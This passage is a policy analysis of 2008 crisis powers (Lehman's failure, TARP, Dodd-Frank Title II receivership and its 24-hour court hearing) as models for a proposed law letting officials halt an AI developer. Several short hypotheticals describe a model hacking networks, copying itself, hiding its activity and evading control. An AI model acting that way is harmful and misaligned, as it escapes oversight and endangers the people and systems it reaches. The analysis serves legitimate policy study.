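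Ball concludes that Paulson made the decision on Lehman, although the law gave it to the Federal Reserve, and that he was worried about the political consequences of another rescue. Paulson had ruled out help for Lehman, explaining, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." The inquiry also found political motives, but gave weight to the lack of a buyer, uncertainty about Lehman's losses, and a mistaken belief that markets were ready for its failure.

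Loosely worded powers can give officials an excuse for inaction, though critics usually worry about officials acting too freely. Officials declined to rescue Lehman and afterwards blamed the law, which was vague enough to make their claim hard to disprove. A halt statute could reduce this problem by requiring officials to record their reasons when they refuse to act on a serious warning, as well as when they issue an order.

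### From a three-page draft to a law

Lehman's failure and AIG's rescue began what the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calls the "worst market disruption in postwar American history". On Saturday 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a bill to create what became the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which ran to two and a half pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab*. The Treasury Department's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) would have let the Secretary buy mortgage-related assets from any financial institution headquartered in the United States, on whatever terms he chose.

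Treasury's draft would have let the Secretary buy assets without first meeting any condition or getting anyone's agreement. It told him only to consider ways of stabilizing markets and protecting taxpayers. His authority to buy would have ended after two years. The $700 billion limit applied to assets "outstanding at any one time", so he could have sold some and bought more. He would have had to report to Congress within three months of first using the power and twice a year after that, but the draft said his decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency".

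JURIST's *Senate Democrats fault lack of judicial review in Bush financial rescue proposal* (2008) reports that Democratic senators attacked the bill's ban on court review for leaving no recourse against bad decisions. Congress removed the ban from the final law. Some observers also thought the bill might unconstitutionally hand Congress's spending power to the executive. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down part of a New Deal law for giving the president "virtually unfettered" discretion, though it has upheld broad delegations since.

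Congressional leaders and the administration reached a tentative agreement by Sunday 28 September, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *U.S. Bailout Plan Update* (2008). The House rejected the bill the next afternoon by 228 votes to 205. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Vote Results for Roll Call 674* (2008) shows that 133 of the 198 voting Republicans opposed a bill their own president had requested, and 95 Democrats joined them. The bill would have passed if twelve opponents had switched their votes. ThinkAdvisor's *Asset Repurchase Measure Fails* (2008) summarized opponents' arguments that the plan was too expensive, likely to fail and "designed behind closed doors". The Dow Jones industrial average was down about 550 points that day when the National Housing Conference's *House Rejects Bailout Plan* reported the defeat.

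The Senate then put the rescue into an unrelated House bill about insurance for mental illness and passed it on 1 October by 74 votes to 25. According to The New American, a magazine hostile to the rescue, the additions to the package included an increase in the deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000, incentives for renewable energy and the renewal of dozens of expiring tax breaks. Of these, only the deposit insurance increase had an obvious connection to a banking panic. The package also raised the alternative minimum tax exemption for married couples from $66,250 to $69,950, according to Vote Smart's *See How Your Politicians Voted*.

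On 3 October the House passed this version by 263 votes to 171. By the party totals in ProPublica's *House Vote 681*, 32 more Democrats and 26 more Republicans voted in favour than on Monday, though most Republicans still voted no. The additions may have won some of those votes, but members had also seen the market fall and heard daily warnings of the worst crisis since the Great Depression. The totals don't show how much each of these influences mattered.

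### Bank shares and carmakers

Instead of buying mortgage securities as planned, the Treasury soon bought shares in banks, which added directly to their capital, and later lent to carmakers. The Act allowed this because its definition of a "troubled asset" covered mortgages, securities based on them, and any other financial instrument that the Secretary judged it necessary to buy for the stability of financial markets. To use that last category, he had to consult the Federal Reserve's chairman and notify Congress in writing. The Treasury's short September draft, which had alarmed senators, was limited to mortgage-related assets, so it would have given the Secretary less choice about what to buy than the law Congress passed.

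Congress originally authorized $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program. Dodd-Frank lowered the limit to $475 billion in 2010, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2016). The office's final figures (2024) show that the Treasury disbursed $444 billion and that the program cost the government $31 billion.

| Use of TARP money | Disbursed ($ billion) | Final result for the government ($ billion) |
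|---|---|---|
| Shares in banks | 205 | Gain of 16 |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | 40 | Gain of 8 |
| AIG, in addition to the Federal Reserve's loans | 68 | Cost of 15 |
| Car industry | 80 | Cost of 12 |
| Partnerships to revive securities markets | 19 | Gain of 3 |
| Help for homeowners with mortgages | 31 | Cost of 31 |
| Community development lenders | 1 | About zero |
| **Total** | **444** | **Cost of 31** |

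The partnerships, which were closest to the original plan, received about 4 percent of the money. Most of the help for homeowners came as grants, so nearly all of it counts as a cost. Support for banks and other financial institutions made a profit overall, even after the loss on AIG.

These results look better than anyone could have counted on. In early 2010 the Congressional Budget Office still expected TARP to cost $109 billion (*The Troubled Asset Relief Program*, 2010). In its final report, the office put the outcome near the low end of the range anticipated at the start and noted that the government had taken substantial financial risks. The $31 billion covers only TARP's cost to the budget, and excludes any harm from the delay in passing it or from leading firms to expect rescue in future.

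### What the delay and the vague text cost

Congress passed a $700 billion program thirteen days after receiving a draft, and removed the draft's worst clause first. This counts against the usual lesson of September 2008, that improvisation failed and officials should have had the right powers ready. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission did find the government "ill prepared for the crisis", as quoted by Rusch in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. But the crisis created the support for the program, which Congress probably would not have passed before Lehman failed, given that the House rejected it even two weeks afterwards.

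Congress sometimes acts before a collapse. In July 2008 it gave the Treasury authority to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies. The Treasury used that authority on 7 September, when their regulator took them over. Congress was able to prepare perhaps because the law concerned particular companies that were already in visible trouble.

Eighteen days passed between Lehman's bankruptcy and TARP's enactment. During the panic, a money market fund that held Lehman's debt took losses, investors pulled out of similar funds, and large industrial companies struggled to sell the short-term debt they relied on for cash. A standby power might have prevented some of this, but it is hard to tell how much. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told the inquiry that runs on other banks would have come even if the government had saved Lehman. TARP's passage did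 not calm markets at once either. ABC30 reported that the Dow was up more than 200 points when the House voted on 3 October but had turned negative an hour later.

Delay would matter far more if the danger were an AI system that kept acting while Congress debated. In 2008 the Federal Reserve could contain some of the damage during the wait with loans, which supported AIG and kept Lehman's New York dealer open for several days. If a model spent eighteen days breaking into computer networks, it might steal data or spread copies of itself, and a law passed afterward could undo neither. An export-control order like the one of June 2026 would not by itself stop the developer's American staff from running the model in the meantime.

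Political support might also arrive later than it did in 2008. House members saw the market react within hours of their vote and reversed it four days later. If a model concealed its activity, lawmakers would have no such signal. They could spend the time before one appeared bargaining over other matters, as the Senate did over tax breaks, and the FRONTIER Act is already caught up in an argument about state law.

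Vague wording would do a different kind of harm in a halt law. Taxpayers in general bore the loss when TARP money went to carmakers, but if officials stretched a halt law to stop a company, that company would bear most of the cost and its rivals would gain. This is a reason to define the grounds for a halt more tightly than TARP defined a troubled asset. It is still the lesser problem in an emergency, because a court can lift a wrongful order and the company can resume work, though it will have lost business. Legislators who write the power in advance can reduce both risks, because they have time to debate definitions that Congress had to settle in days in 2008.

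## Title II of Dodd-Frank: seizing a failing financial company

In July 2010, twenty-two months after Lehman's bankruptcy, Congress gave officials the power they had lacked when the firm failed. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, also known as the Orderly Liquidation Authority, lets the FDIC take over a failing financial company, keep its important businesses open, and impose the losses on its shareholders and creditors. Congress attached far more conditions to this authority than the Treasury had proposed for its own powers in September 2008.

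### Which companies officials can seize

No list exists of companies subject to Title II, so officials decide case by case as a company nears failure. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for Title II cover American bank holding companies, other firms that the Federal Reserve supervises, and companies that earn at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities. They exclude insured banks, which the FDIC can already seize under older law. Title II was not an option for Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023, because it had no holding company, according to the Government Accountability Office's July 2025 report *Financial Company Bankruptcies*.

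An AI developer would also fall outside the definition, however large it was, because it earns its money from software.

### The three keys

Officials call the approval process "three keys" because three authorities normally have to agree. The Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC's board each vote on a written recommendation. Approval takes two-thirds of the members then serving on each board, so vacant seats cannot block a seizure. With all seven Federal Reserve governors in office, five must vote in favour. The Treasury Secretary then decides, in consultation with the President.

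The two boards can consider a recommendation at the Secretary's request or on their own initiative, so a reluctant Secretary might receive a formal recommendation without having asked for one. The Secretary could still decline to act, but there would be a written record of what the boards had advised and why.

The second of the three required approvals depends on the type of company. If the company or its largest American subsidiary is a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for itself and its customers, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC's board. This would probably have applied to Lehman. For an insurer, the Director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve instead. That office is part of the Treasury, so the Treasury holds two of the three approvals for an insurer. In both cases the Federal Reserve still votes, and the other agencies must consult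 the FDIC.

Insurance companies themselves stay under state law even after the Secretary's decision, but if the state regulator has not gone to court within 60 days, the FDIC can file the case in its place. In a failure like AIG's, the FDIC could probably seize the parent company while state regulators dealt with the insurance subsidiaries.

### What officials must find

The recommendation has to cover eight topics, among them the likely effect on poor and minority communities, the chance of a private rescue, and the reasons why bankruptcy would not be appropriate. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section then requires the Secretary to make seven findings:

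- The company is in default or in danger of default.
- Its failure and resolution under ordinary law, usually bankruptcy, would seriously harm American financial stability.
- No viable private-sector alternative can prevent the default.
- The effect on creditors, trading partners and shareholders is appropriate, given what the seizure would do for financial stability.
- The seizure would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account its cost to the Treasury and the risk that it encourages recklessness elsewhere.
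- A regulator has ordered the company to convert any debt that it can be ordered to convert, usually into shares.
- The company meets the definition of a financial company.

A company is in default or in danger of default if any one of four things is true or likely: it is entering bankruptcy; it faces losses that would use up nearly all its capital, with no reasonable prospect of avoiding them; its assets are worth less than its debts; or it cannot pay its bills as they fall due. The last condition covers a solvent company that has run out of cash. Lehman had almost run out of cash, so under Title II officials would not have had to settle whether it was solvent.

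The finding about private alternatives would have been harder to make that weekend. Barclays was still negotiating on Sunday, and a Secretary could hardly have declared a private rescue impossible before those talks failed. But waiting can use up the company's money, and the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) acknowledges the tension between giving a troubled company time to recover and seizing it while it can still fund its subsidiaries. As with ordinary banks, the FDIC would prefer to take over late on a Friday.

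If the Secretary makes all seven findings, the law requires a seizure. The Secretary has discretion only in making the findings, several of which are forecasts. The company's directors can consent to the seizure or force the Secretary to seek approval from a federal court, which has 24 hours to rule on two of the findings.

Congressional leaders must receive a written summary within 24 hours of the FDIC's appointment. The FDIC must file a report within 60 days and publish it, subject to confidentiality. The Government Accountability Office later reviews the decision, and an inspector general must examine whether the company's regulator contributed to the failure. The FDIC normally has three years to finish the receivership and can get two one-year extensions.

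### What the FDIC can do as receiver

Under the U.S. Code, the FDIC gets much the same control over the company as it has over a failed bank, so it can run the business and transfer assets and debts without anyone's consent. It can also merge the company with another, although some mergers need other agencies' approval and a short waiting period. It can repudiate contracts, which means it stops performing them and the other party can claim compensation.

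The FDIC must remove the managers responsible for the failure. It would replace the board and the chief executive, and it keeps a roster of vetted people who could take over. It expects to retain most other staff, because they know the systems and the customers. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Orderly Liquidation Authority and Bankruptcy Reform* (2018), the FDIC can recover pay from current or former senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible for the failure. Any pay the company still owes its senior executives and directors ranks behind every other claim except those of shareholders.

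Derivatives and short-term secured loans need special treatment because ordinary bankruptcy often lets counterparties cancel them at once. Title II makes counterparties wait one business day, during which the FDIC can move the contracts to a healthy company. After the transfer, counterparties cannot cancel merely because of the failure. Foreign courts might not have respected this rule, so in 2017 American regulators made the largest banks write similar terms into their contracts.

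A one-day pause is useful only if the FDIC already knows which contracts exist and where to send them. In 2008, officials knew too little about Lehman's contracts to have moved them in a day. Large banks now file plans for how they could be wound down, known as living wills, which give the FDIC much of this information before a failure.

### Letting only the parent company fail

A large financial group can consist of hundreds of companies in many countries. If each entered its own insolvency proceeding, courts and regulators would compete for the assets, and shared services such as payroll and computing could stop. To avoid this, the FDIC published its single-point-of-entry strategy in 2013. Only the parent company enters receivership, while the bank, the broker-dealer and the other subsidiaries stay open.

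A hypothetical financial group has $1 trillion of assets, all held by its subsidiaries. The parent company has raised $100 billion from shareholders and $100 billion by selling long-term bonds. It has spent $120 billion of this on shares in the subsidiaries and lent them the other $80 billion. The subsidiaries then lose $120 billion.

| | Before the losses ($ billion) | After the losses ($ billion) |
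|---|---|---|
| Assets of the group | 1,000 | 880 |
| Owed to depositors and other outside creditors of the subsidiaries | 800 | 800 |
| Owed to the parent's bondholders | 100 | 100 |
| Left for the parent's shareholders | 100 | −20 |

The FDIC seizes the parent and transfers its shares in the subsidiaries, and its loans to them, to a bridge company, which the FDIC charters temporarily. The parent's own bonds and shares stay in the receivership. The subsidiaries have no capital left, so the bridge company cancels, say, $60 billion of the loans. This reduces the subsidiaries' debt and gives them the same amount of new capital, without any public money.

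The bridge company still owns $60 billion in shares and $20 billion in loans. If nothing else changes, the bondholders eventually receive new securities worth that $80 billion, or 80 cents on the dollar. The shareholders get nothing. Depositors and others with claims on the subsidiaries lose nothing, so they have less reason to run. The FDIC expects the exchange of old bonds for new securities to take at least nine months.

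The strategy depends on the parent having enough long-term debt. If the subsidiaries in the example had lost $250 billion, shareholders and bondholders would have absorbed $200 billion, and some of the subsidiaries' own creditors would have been exposed to the remaining $50 billion. The FDIC accepts that it might then have to put a bank or broker-dealer into a separate proceeding.

To make this less likely, a Federal Reserve rule in effect since 2017 requires the eight largest and most interconnected American banking groups to maintain a minimum of such debt. The rule also bars their parent companies from borrowing short-term from outsiders, so the bondholders who would absorb the losses cannot demand their money back overnight.

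### Where the money comes from

Cancelling loans to the subsidiaries restores their capital but doesn't give them cash. Depositors might still withdraw, and other lenders might refuse to renew short-term loans until they trust the new managers. The FDIC can respond by using the Orderly Liquidation Fund, which it finances by borrowing from the Treasury when needed instead of building up money in advance. It can lend the borrowed cash to the bridge company or use the Treasury credit line to guarantee private loans.

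The Treasury Secretary must approve each advance and sets its interest rate and duration. The FDIC and the Secretary must also agree on a plan for the liquidation and the use of the money. The FDIC can supply cash but cannot take an ownership stake in the bridge company, whereas the government took a stake of about 80 percent in AIG in 2008.

At first, the FDIC can borrow up to 10 percent of the company's total assets shown in its latest financial statements. For the hypothetical group, that is $100 billion, even though its assets have since fallen in value. The FDIC has 30 days to estimate what the assets are now worth. The limit then becomes 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment, provided the FDIC and the Treasury have agreed on a repayment schedule. If the FDIC values the assets at $880 billion and all of them are available, the limit rises to $792 billion.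 If only $500 billion is available, the limit is $450 billion.

The first limit could be too low. The subsidiaries owe outsiders $800 billion, so $100 billion would cover withdrawals of an eighth of that. Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in one day. A large group would have other sources of cash, including government bonds it can sell, and the FDIC could raise the limit sooner by finishing the valuation and the repayment schedule early. But valuing nearly a trillion dollars of assets during a panic would be difficult.

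The later limit may instead be too high. In this example it exceeds the $700 billion that Congress first authorized for all of TARP. Officials expect to borrow far less, and only for a short time, but they could borrow up to the limit for a single company without a new vote in Congress.

The failed company repays the Treasury first, from asset sales or by borrowing from private lenders again. This debt ranks ahead of all other unsecured claims left in the receivership. If the company cannot repay everything, the FDIC must charge other large financial companies for the difference within five years. If the FDIC had borrowed $150 billion and recovered $140 billion, those companies would owe $10 billion. However, GAO's report lists the regulations for such charges among the rules the FDIC still had to develop.

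### Does Title II end bailouts or fund them?

The U.S. Treasury reviewed Title II on President Trump's orders and concluded in 2018 that it gave officials "far too much unchecked administrative discretion". The FDIC can sometimes treat similar creditors differently, which could let it favour some of them in what is nominally a liquidation. Lenders who expect such protection have less reason to avoid risky firms. The Treasury also objected that the court could examine only two of the Secretary's seven findings and that the bridge company paid no tax.

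The Treasury recommended making bankruptcy work better for financial companies so that officials would rarely need Title II. Under its proposal, a judge could approve the transfer of a failed parent's assets to a new company within 48 hours, and shareholders and long-term creditors would bear the losses much as they would in a single-point-of-entry seizure. The Treasury also wanted loans from the fund to have good collateral, high interest rates and fixed terms, and it wanted other financial companies to be charged sooner if the failed firm did not repay.

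The Treasury nevertheless advised Congress to keep Title II for extraordinary cases. Without it, a bankrupt financial company might find no private lender during a panic, and the government could end up improvising a rescue. Foreign regulators might also make American banks hold more capital in their countries if they thought the US government had no emergency plan. The review is persuasive partly because the Treasury disliked so much of the law and still thought it safer than having nothing.

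Whether a seizure counts as a bailout depends on whose losses one considers, but it is best understood as a rescue of the subsidiaries' creditors in which the parent's investors take the first losses. In the hypothetical group, shareholders lose everything and bondholders lose a fifth of their money. Depositors above the insurance limit and the subsidiaries' trading partners are paid in full, possibly with the help of a Treasury loan. Taxpayers should recover the loan, but other financial companies may have to cover a failure they did not cause.

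A Title II seizure works only if officials are willing to impose losses on bondholders while markets are falling. The FDIC said in 2024 that it was ready to carry one out, but its chairman, Martin Gruenberg, conceded that until the agency had done so with one of the largest American banks, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

Outside readers were less impressed by the FDIC's account. The law firm Freshfields, in *FDIC Releases Report Describing How It Would Resolve a U.S. GSIB* (2024), called it the fullest description so far but found little new in it. The consultancy Federal Financial Analytics titled its assessment *FDIC Plan to Resolve GSIBs Fails to Answer Many Key Questions* (2024).

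In 2023 the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had not kept a consistent focus on preparing for Title II, and made 17 recommendations. By March 2025 the FDIC had fully addressed seven of them, according to GAO. The agency had set up a program of readiness exercises but had not finished its plans for important financial companies other than banks. FDIC officials warned that staff cuts could delay the remaining work.

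### What a law for halting AI developers could copy

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce alone would decide whether to halt a developer. Requiring several approvals, as Title II does, would be a stronger check, and getting them would not have to take long. The FDIC points out that agencies have quickly completed a similar vote for the systemic risk exception, including in early 2023.

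Finding suitable people to give the other approvals would be harder. Federal Reserve governors serve fixed terms and have their own staff of bank supervisors. No federal body combines that independence with expertise in AI. Requiring the Homeland Security Secretary's approval would add expertise, but the President can dismiss either Secretary, so the extra approval would be a weak check on an order the President wanted.

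One compromise would let the Commerce Secretary issue the 45-day provisional order alone but require a more independent body to approve a final order. The Secretary could then act at once in an emergency, and that body would have several weeks to examine the evidence.

Title II's written findings would also be useful with some changes. An AI statute could require officials to find that the developer cannot or will not remove the danger in time, instead of finding that no private rescue is available. It could also require them to explain why halting this model would reduce the harm. If rival models had the same capability, officials would have to address that fact, but it would not automatically prevent an order the way it would under Maldonado's proposal. A finding about the effect on hospitals and other customers could replace the one about creditors. Seven findings might be too many for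 a provisional order but would be reasonable for a final one.

A halt also requires people ready to carry it out. The FDIC has replacement managers and contractors it can call on, and it studies the largest banks' structures before they fail. An AI agency would need engineers who could confirm that a model had stopped running in every data centre, protect its weights from theft, and help keep the developer's safer models available. They would have to learn each developer's systems beforehand. The inspector general's findings suggest that even an agency with decades of experience can neglect this preparation when it has no recent emergency to justify the cost.

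Much of the rest of Title II would be unnecessary or harmful in a halt. A developer with a dangerous model may be solvent and highly profitable, so officials might be unable to use a law that required them to find the company in danger of default. They would have no reason to liquidate the company or wipe out its shareholders, who could keep their investment during the halt. Selling the company's assets, which is often sensible after a bank failure, could transfer the dangerous model to another firm.

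The short stay on cancelling contracts might still help a solvent developer. Its lenders and cloud-computing suppliers could have contracts that let them withdraw if the government suspended its main product. If they all withdrew at once, a 45-day order could bankrupt the company. A halt law could bar them from cancelling solely because of the order, as long as the developer kept paying its bills.

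## The sealed 24-hour court hearing

A company that resists seizure under Title II gets a private court hearing before it can be seized, and the court has one day to rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model at once, before any court hearing, and the developer might wait more than six weeks before it could bring an ordinary court challenge.

### From petition to appeal

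Under section 5382 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary notifies the company and the FDIC after making the seven findings. If the company's board consents, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver without going to court. Otherwise the Secretary files a sealed petition in the federal district court in Washington, together with the findings and the agencies' recommendation.

The company can oppose the petition at the hearing, but the judge reviews only the findings that it is in default or in danger of default and that it is a financial company under Title II's definition. The company cannot contest the findings that its bankruptcy would harm financial stability and that no private rescue is available.

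The judge has 24 hours from receiving the petition to rule. A judge who upholds both findings must authorize the seizure immediately. A judge who rejects either one must give the Secretary written reasons and an immediate chance to amend and refile the petition, so a company that wins could face a corrected petition the same day. If the judge does not rule in time, the law treats the petition as granted and the liquidation begins.

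The company's board can appeal within 30 days, even though the FDIC has by then taken over the board's other powers. The case goes to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit and then, if the justices agree to hear it, to the Supreme Court. Both courts must move quickly, may consider only the same two findings, and cannot suspend the seizure in the meantime. By the time the company won an appeal, the FDIC might have dismissed its managers and transferred its subsidiaries, and section 5382 contains no procedure for a court to undo those steps.

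Anyone who recklessly reveals the Secretary's decision, the petition or the existence of the court case faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

Directors have a personal reason to avoid the hearing by consenting to the seizure. Under *12 U.S.C. § 5387* (FindLaw), they are not liable to shareholders or creditors for consenting in good faith. A shareholder can still sue them, but the suit should fail unless the shareholder can show bad faith. Directors who resist get no such protection from this provision, so many boards would probably consent. A company whose board consents also gives up its right to appeal.

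### The arbitrary-and-capricious standard

The judge may reject a finding only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", a standard federal courts apply to many agency decisions. Under this standard, a judge checks whether officials reasoned sensibly from the evidence and cannot overturn a decision merely because he or she would have made a different one.

Suppose a company has $30 billion of cash and its customers are withdrawing $5 billion a day. The Secretary concludes that the cash will run out in six days. The company expects withdrawals to slow and the cash to last a month. A judge who found the company's forecast slightly more likely would still have to uphold the Secretary's conclusion, because it is a reasonable reading of the same figures. But if the Secretary had overlooked a signed agreement for a $40 billion loan, the judge could find the conclusion arbitrary.

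Unlike the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency decisions, Title II does not tell courts to set aside a decision that is "otherwise not in accordance with law". In *Dodd-Frank Orderly Liquidation Authority*, Merrill and Merrill (2014) ask whether this omission stops the judge from deciding legal questions, such as whether the Secretary has misread the definition of a financial company. They think Title II would very likely be unconstitutional if it did. A court would probably avoid that result by reading Title II's standard of review broadly, but it would have to settle the point within the same 24 hours.

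### Too little time, too few issues and no notice

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without "due process of law". This usually requires notice and a fair chance to be heard beforehand. The government can act first in an emergency, but it must then promptly offer a hearing. Merrill (2013), in *Constitutional Problems Associated with Dodd-Frank Title II*, told a House committee that Title II meets neither requirement, because the hearing beforehand is too limited to be meaningful and no full hearing follows.

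A dispute over whether a company is in danger of default could involve hundreds of accounting questions, and Merrill and Merrill find it "inconceivable" that the company could prepare a coherent rebuttal and the judge could reach a considered decision in 24 hours. This is somewhat overstated, since the judge only has to check the Secretary's reasoning, not redo the accounts. But the company's lawyers still have to find the flaw in that reasoning, and they may see the full argument for the first time that day.

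Excluding five of the seven findings from the judge's review is harder to defend. Officials are better placed than a judge to predict how a bankruptcy would affect financial stability, but another excluded finding is that a regulator has ordered the company to convert any debt it can be ordered to convert. A judge could check that in minutes by reading the order.

Only the company receives notice. Its bondholders may lose money and its executives may lose their jobs, but anyone who told them about the petition could go to prison. Creditors can later sue over the size or rank of their claims, but they cannot use that process to argue that the seizure was unjustified. Merrill also thinks the ban on disclosure may violate the First Amendment, because the company could be prosecuted for truthfully reporting that the government had brought a case against it.

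He also objects under Article III of the Constitution, which gives the judicial power to independent courts. Title II uses a court's authority to approve a seizure but gives the judge little real power to refuse. Scott (2012), in *Dodd-Frank*, took a similar view of the law as a whole, arguing that the discretion it gives the Treasury Secretary goes far beyond banking law and raises serious constitutional problems.

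### The comparison with bank receiverships

Defenders of Title II can reply that officials have long seized banks without formal notice. The Supreme Court upheld such a seizure in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). Justice Robert Jackson called it a "drastic procedure" but accepted it because a bank could not keep its credit during an investigation. A public hearing on whether a large financial company was about to default would very likely start a run, even if the company won.

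This is a good defence of secrecy and speed, but Merrill and Merrill point out that the owners in *Fahey* had extensive hearing rights within days of the seizure. An ordinary failed bank can also sue within 30 days to have the FDIC removed as receiver. Under the U.S. Code, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can bring a similar lawsuit, which the court must decide "upon the merits". Supervisors have usually raised their concerns with a bank for some time before closing it, so the bank has had some chance to answer them. Title II does not require any such warning.

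The original House version of Title II followed the banking model. The government would have appointed the FDIC first, and the company could then have sued to set the appointment aside. The Senate version required a court order before the seizure, and the final law adopted that version. Merrill would return to the House approach and let any affected party sue, with no limit on the issues or on the time the court could take. He concedes that a judge would be reluctant to reverse a receivership already under way, but thinks the prospect of a full review would make officials more careful.

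The U.S. Treasury also recommended stronger judicial review in 2018. Its proposal would let courts examine all seven findings, still under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, and gave Congress two options for changing the timing. Under the first, the FDIC would take over immediately and the company would have 30 days to sue to remove it, with no secrecy rule and no deadline for the judge. Under the second, the 24-hour hearing would remain, but the appeals court would consider every issue afresh and could hear arguments the company had not had time to make at that hearing.

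The Treasury did not choose between them. In favor of keeping the one-day hearing, it argued that even a hurried judge might stop a clear abuse of power before it did any damage. This matters for a financial company because, if a judge rules months later, there may be little of the company left to return.

### The Big Spring lawsuit

State National Bank, a small bank in Big Spring, Texas, sued in 2012 to overturn several parts of Dodd-Frank. The other plaintiffs were two advocacy groups and eleven states (Huvelle, 2013, *State National Bank of Big Spring et al v. Geithner et al*). The states challenged only Title II.

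The states' pension funds held bonds issued by large financial companies. The states argued that these bonds were already worth less because the FDIC could treat similar creditors differently after seizing a company. They claimed that Title II violated the constitutional requirement of uniform bankruptcy laws, delegated too much power to officials and denied creditors due process.

Judge Ellen Huvelle dismissed the case without deciding whether the states' claims were valid. The D.C. Circuit upheld her decision on Title II in *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew* (2015), in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice. The court held that the states lacked standing, because they had not shown a real injury that a court could remedy, and that their claim was unripe, or premature. Title II could hurt them only if the government seized a company whose bonds they held and then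 treated them worse than similar creditors. They had not shown that their bonds had lost any value in the meantime. The court observed that, on the states' theory, almost any investor could challenge any bankruptcy law.

The government acknowledged that the states can raise their arguments again if a seizure ever harms them. The first court to decide whether Title II is constitutional might therefore have to do so during a financial crisis. Merrill had warned Congress that opponents of a seizure would raise these objections to stop it, and that the resulting delay and confusion could defeat the law's purpose.

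State National Bank did better with its challenge to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another agency that Dodd-Frank created. The bureau already regulated the bank, so the appeals court let that claim proceed. It quoted the Supreme Court's view that a company should not have to "bet the farm" by breaking a law to challenge it. An AI developer that had to file reports under the FRONTIER Act would be in a similar position and could probably challenge the structure of the new regime early. A judge might still find a challenge to the halt power premature until Commerce had used it.

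### When a developer could get to court

Under the U.S. House bill, a developer that receives a provisional order has 10 days to request a Commerce Department hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. Courts cannot suspend or review the provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except in a case claiming that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional.

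The table shows the longest possible timetable for a hypothetical order served on 1 March 2027, if the developer waits until the last day to request a hearing and sues as soon as the final order appears.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | Provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | 10 | Last day to request a hearing |
| 10 April | 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision |
| 15 April | 45 | Provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it; the developer can now challenge a final order in court |
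| 25 April | 55 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule |
| 14 July | 135 | Final order expires unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer could therefore wait 45 days for access to ordinary court review, and longer for a ruling. The court must expedite the case but has no deadline for deciding it. If the court took more than 80 days to rule after setting its schedule, the first final order would expire before the judgment.

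The developer can shorten the provisional order slightly by requesting a hearing at once. If it did so on 1 March, the Secretary would have to decide by 31 March, and the provisional order would end by 7 April, seven days later. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the provisional order would still expire on 15 April, and no final order could follow until the Secretary decided. In a Title II case, by contrast, the seizure goes ahead if the court misses its deadline.

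The hearing gives the developer some advantages that a company facing seizure lacks. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. But the hearing is a poor substitute for an independent judge, because the Secretary who issued the order also makes the final decision on the developer's challenge, even if a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary conducts the hearing.

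The bill also leaves a gap, because the developer never gets ordinary court review of a provisional order that the Secretary lets expire without issuing a final one. A Secretary with weak evidence could keep a model offline for more than a month and then drop the matter. Commerce could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but by then a rival might have taken many of the developer's customers.

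Once a final order exists, the developer can sue in the same Washington court that hears Title II petitions. The court applies the full arbitrary-and-capricious standard, including "otherwise not in accordance with law", so the developer can raise legal as well as factual arguments. It can also challenge the finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court determines that it is arbitrary or unlawful and suspends it. A developer with a promising but unproven case would therefore have to keep its model offline.

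If the developer ignored a final order and the government sued to enforce it, the developer could not then raise these arguments to dispute the order's validity.

### Secrecy and speed in an AI case

Title II keeps the case secret mainly to prevent a run, but an AI developer has no depositors to start one. Customers would notice within minutes if a widely used model stopped working, as they did in June 2026. A criminal penalty for revealing that such an order exists would achieve little and could deter employees from telling Congress about an abuse.

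Secrecy about the evidence is easier to justify. A test report might describe a way to get past a model's safeguards or a weakness in the systems that protect its weights. Publishing it could help attackers and expose trade secrets. A court could seal those details and still disclose the case's existence and the general reason for the order. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach when Commerce publishes final orders. Keeping a planned order secret for a few hours may also be justified if the order concerns a model that has already evaded control and can read the company's internal messages.

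A one-day hearing would be difficult because most of the evidence would come from model evaluations, which test what a model can do. Suppose a model broke into a simulated power company in 12 of 40 attempts. The developer might reply that the testers had switched off its safeguards and that a real power company would have had staff watching for intruders. Experts could need weeks to decide how much these objections matter, and they have fewer agreed rules than accountants do.

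The arbitrary-and-capricious standard makes the judge's task easier. In a day, a judge could probably determine whether the testers had used the version the Secretary wants to halt, whether the Secretary had considered the missing safeguards, and whether any evidence connected a simulated break-in to harm on the scale the bill requires. This review would catch a careless or politically motivated order, but it would be much less useful in a close case where two competent groups of testers disagreed.

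Limiting the judge to reviewing a few findings, as Title II does, would work badly for AI. A judge in a Title II case can at least examine whether the company is failing, which is a large part of the case for seizing it. The case for halting an AI developer would depend almost entirely on a prediction that its model will cause serious harm. If the judge could not review that prediction, they could do little more than confirm that the developer had used enough computing power for the law to apply.

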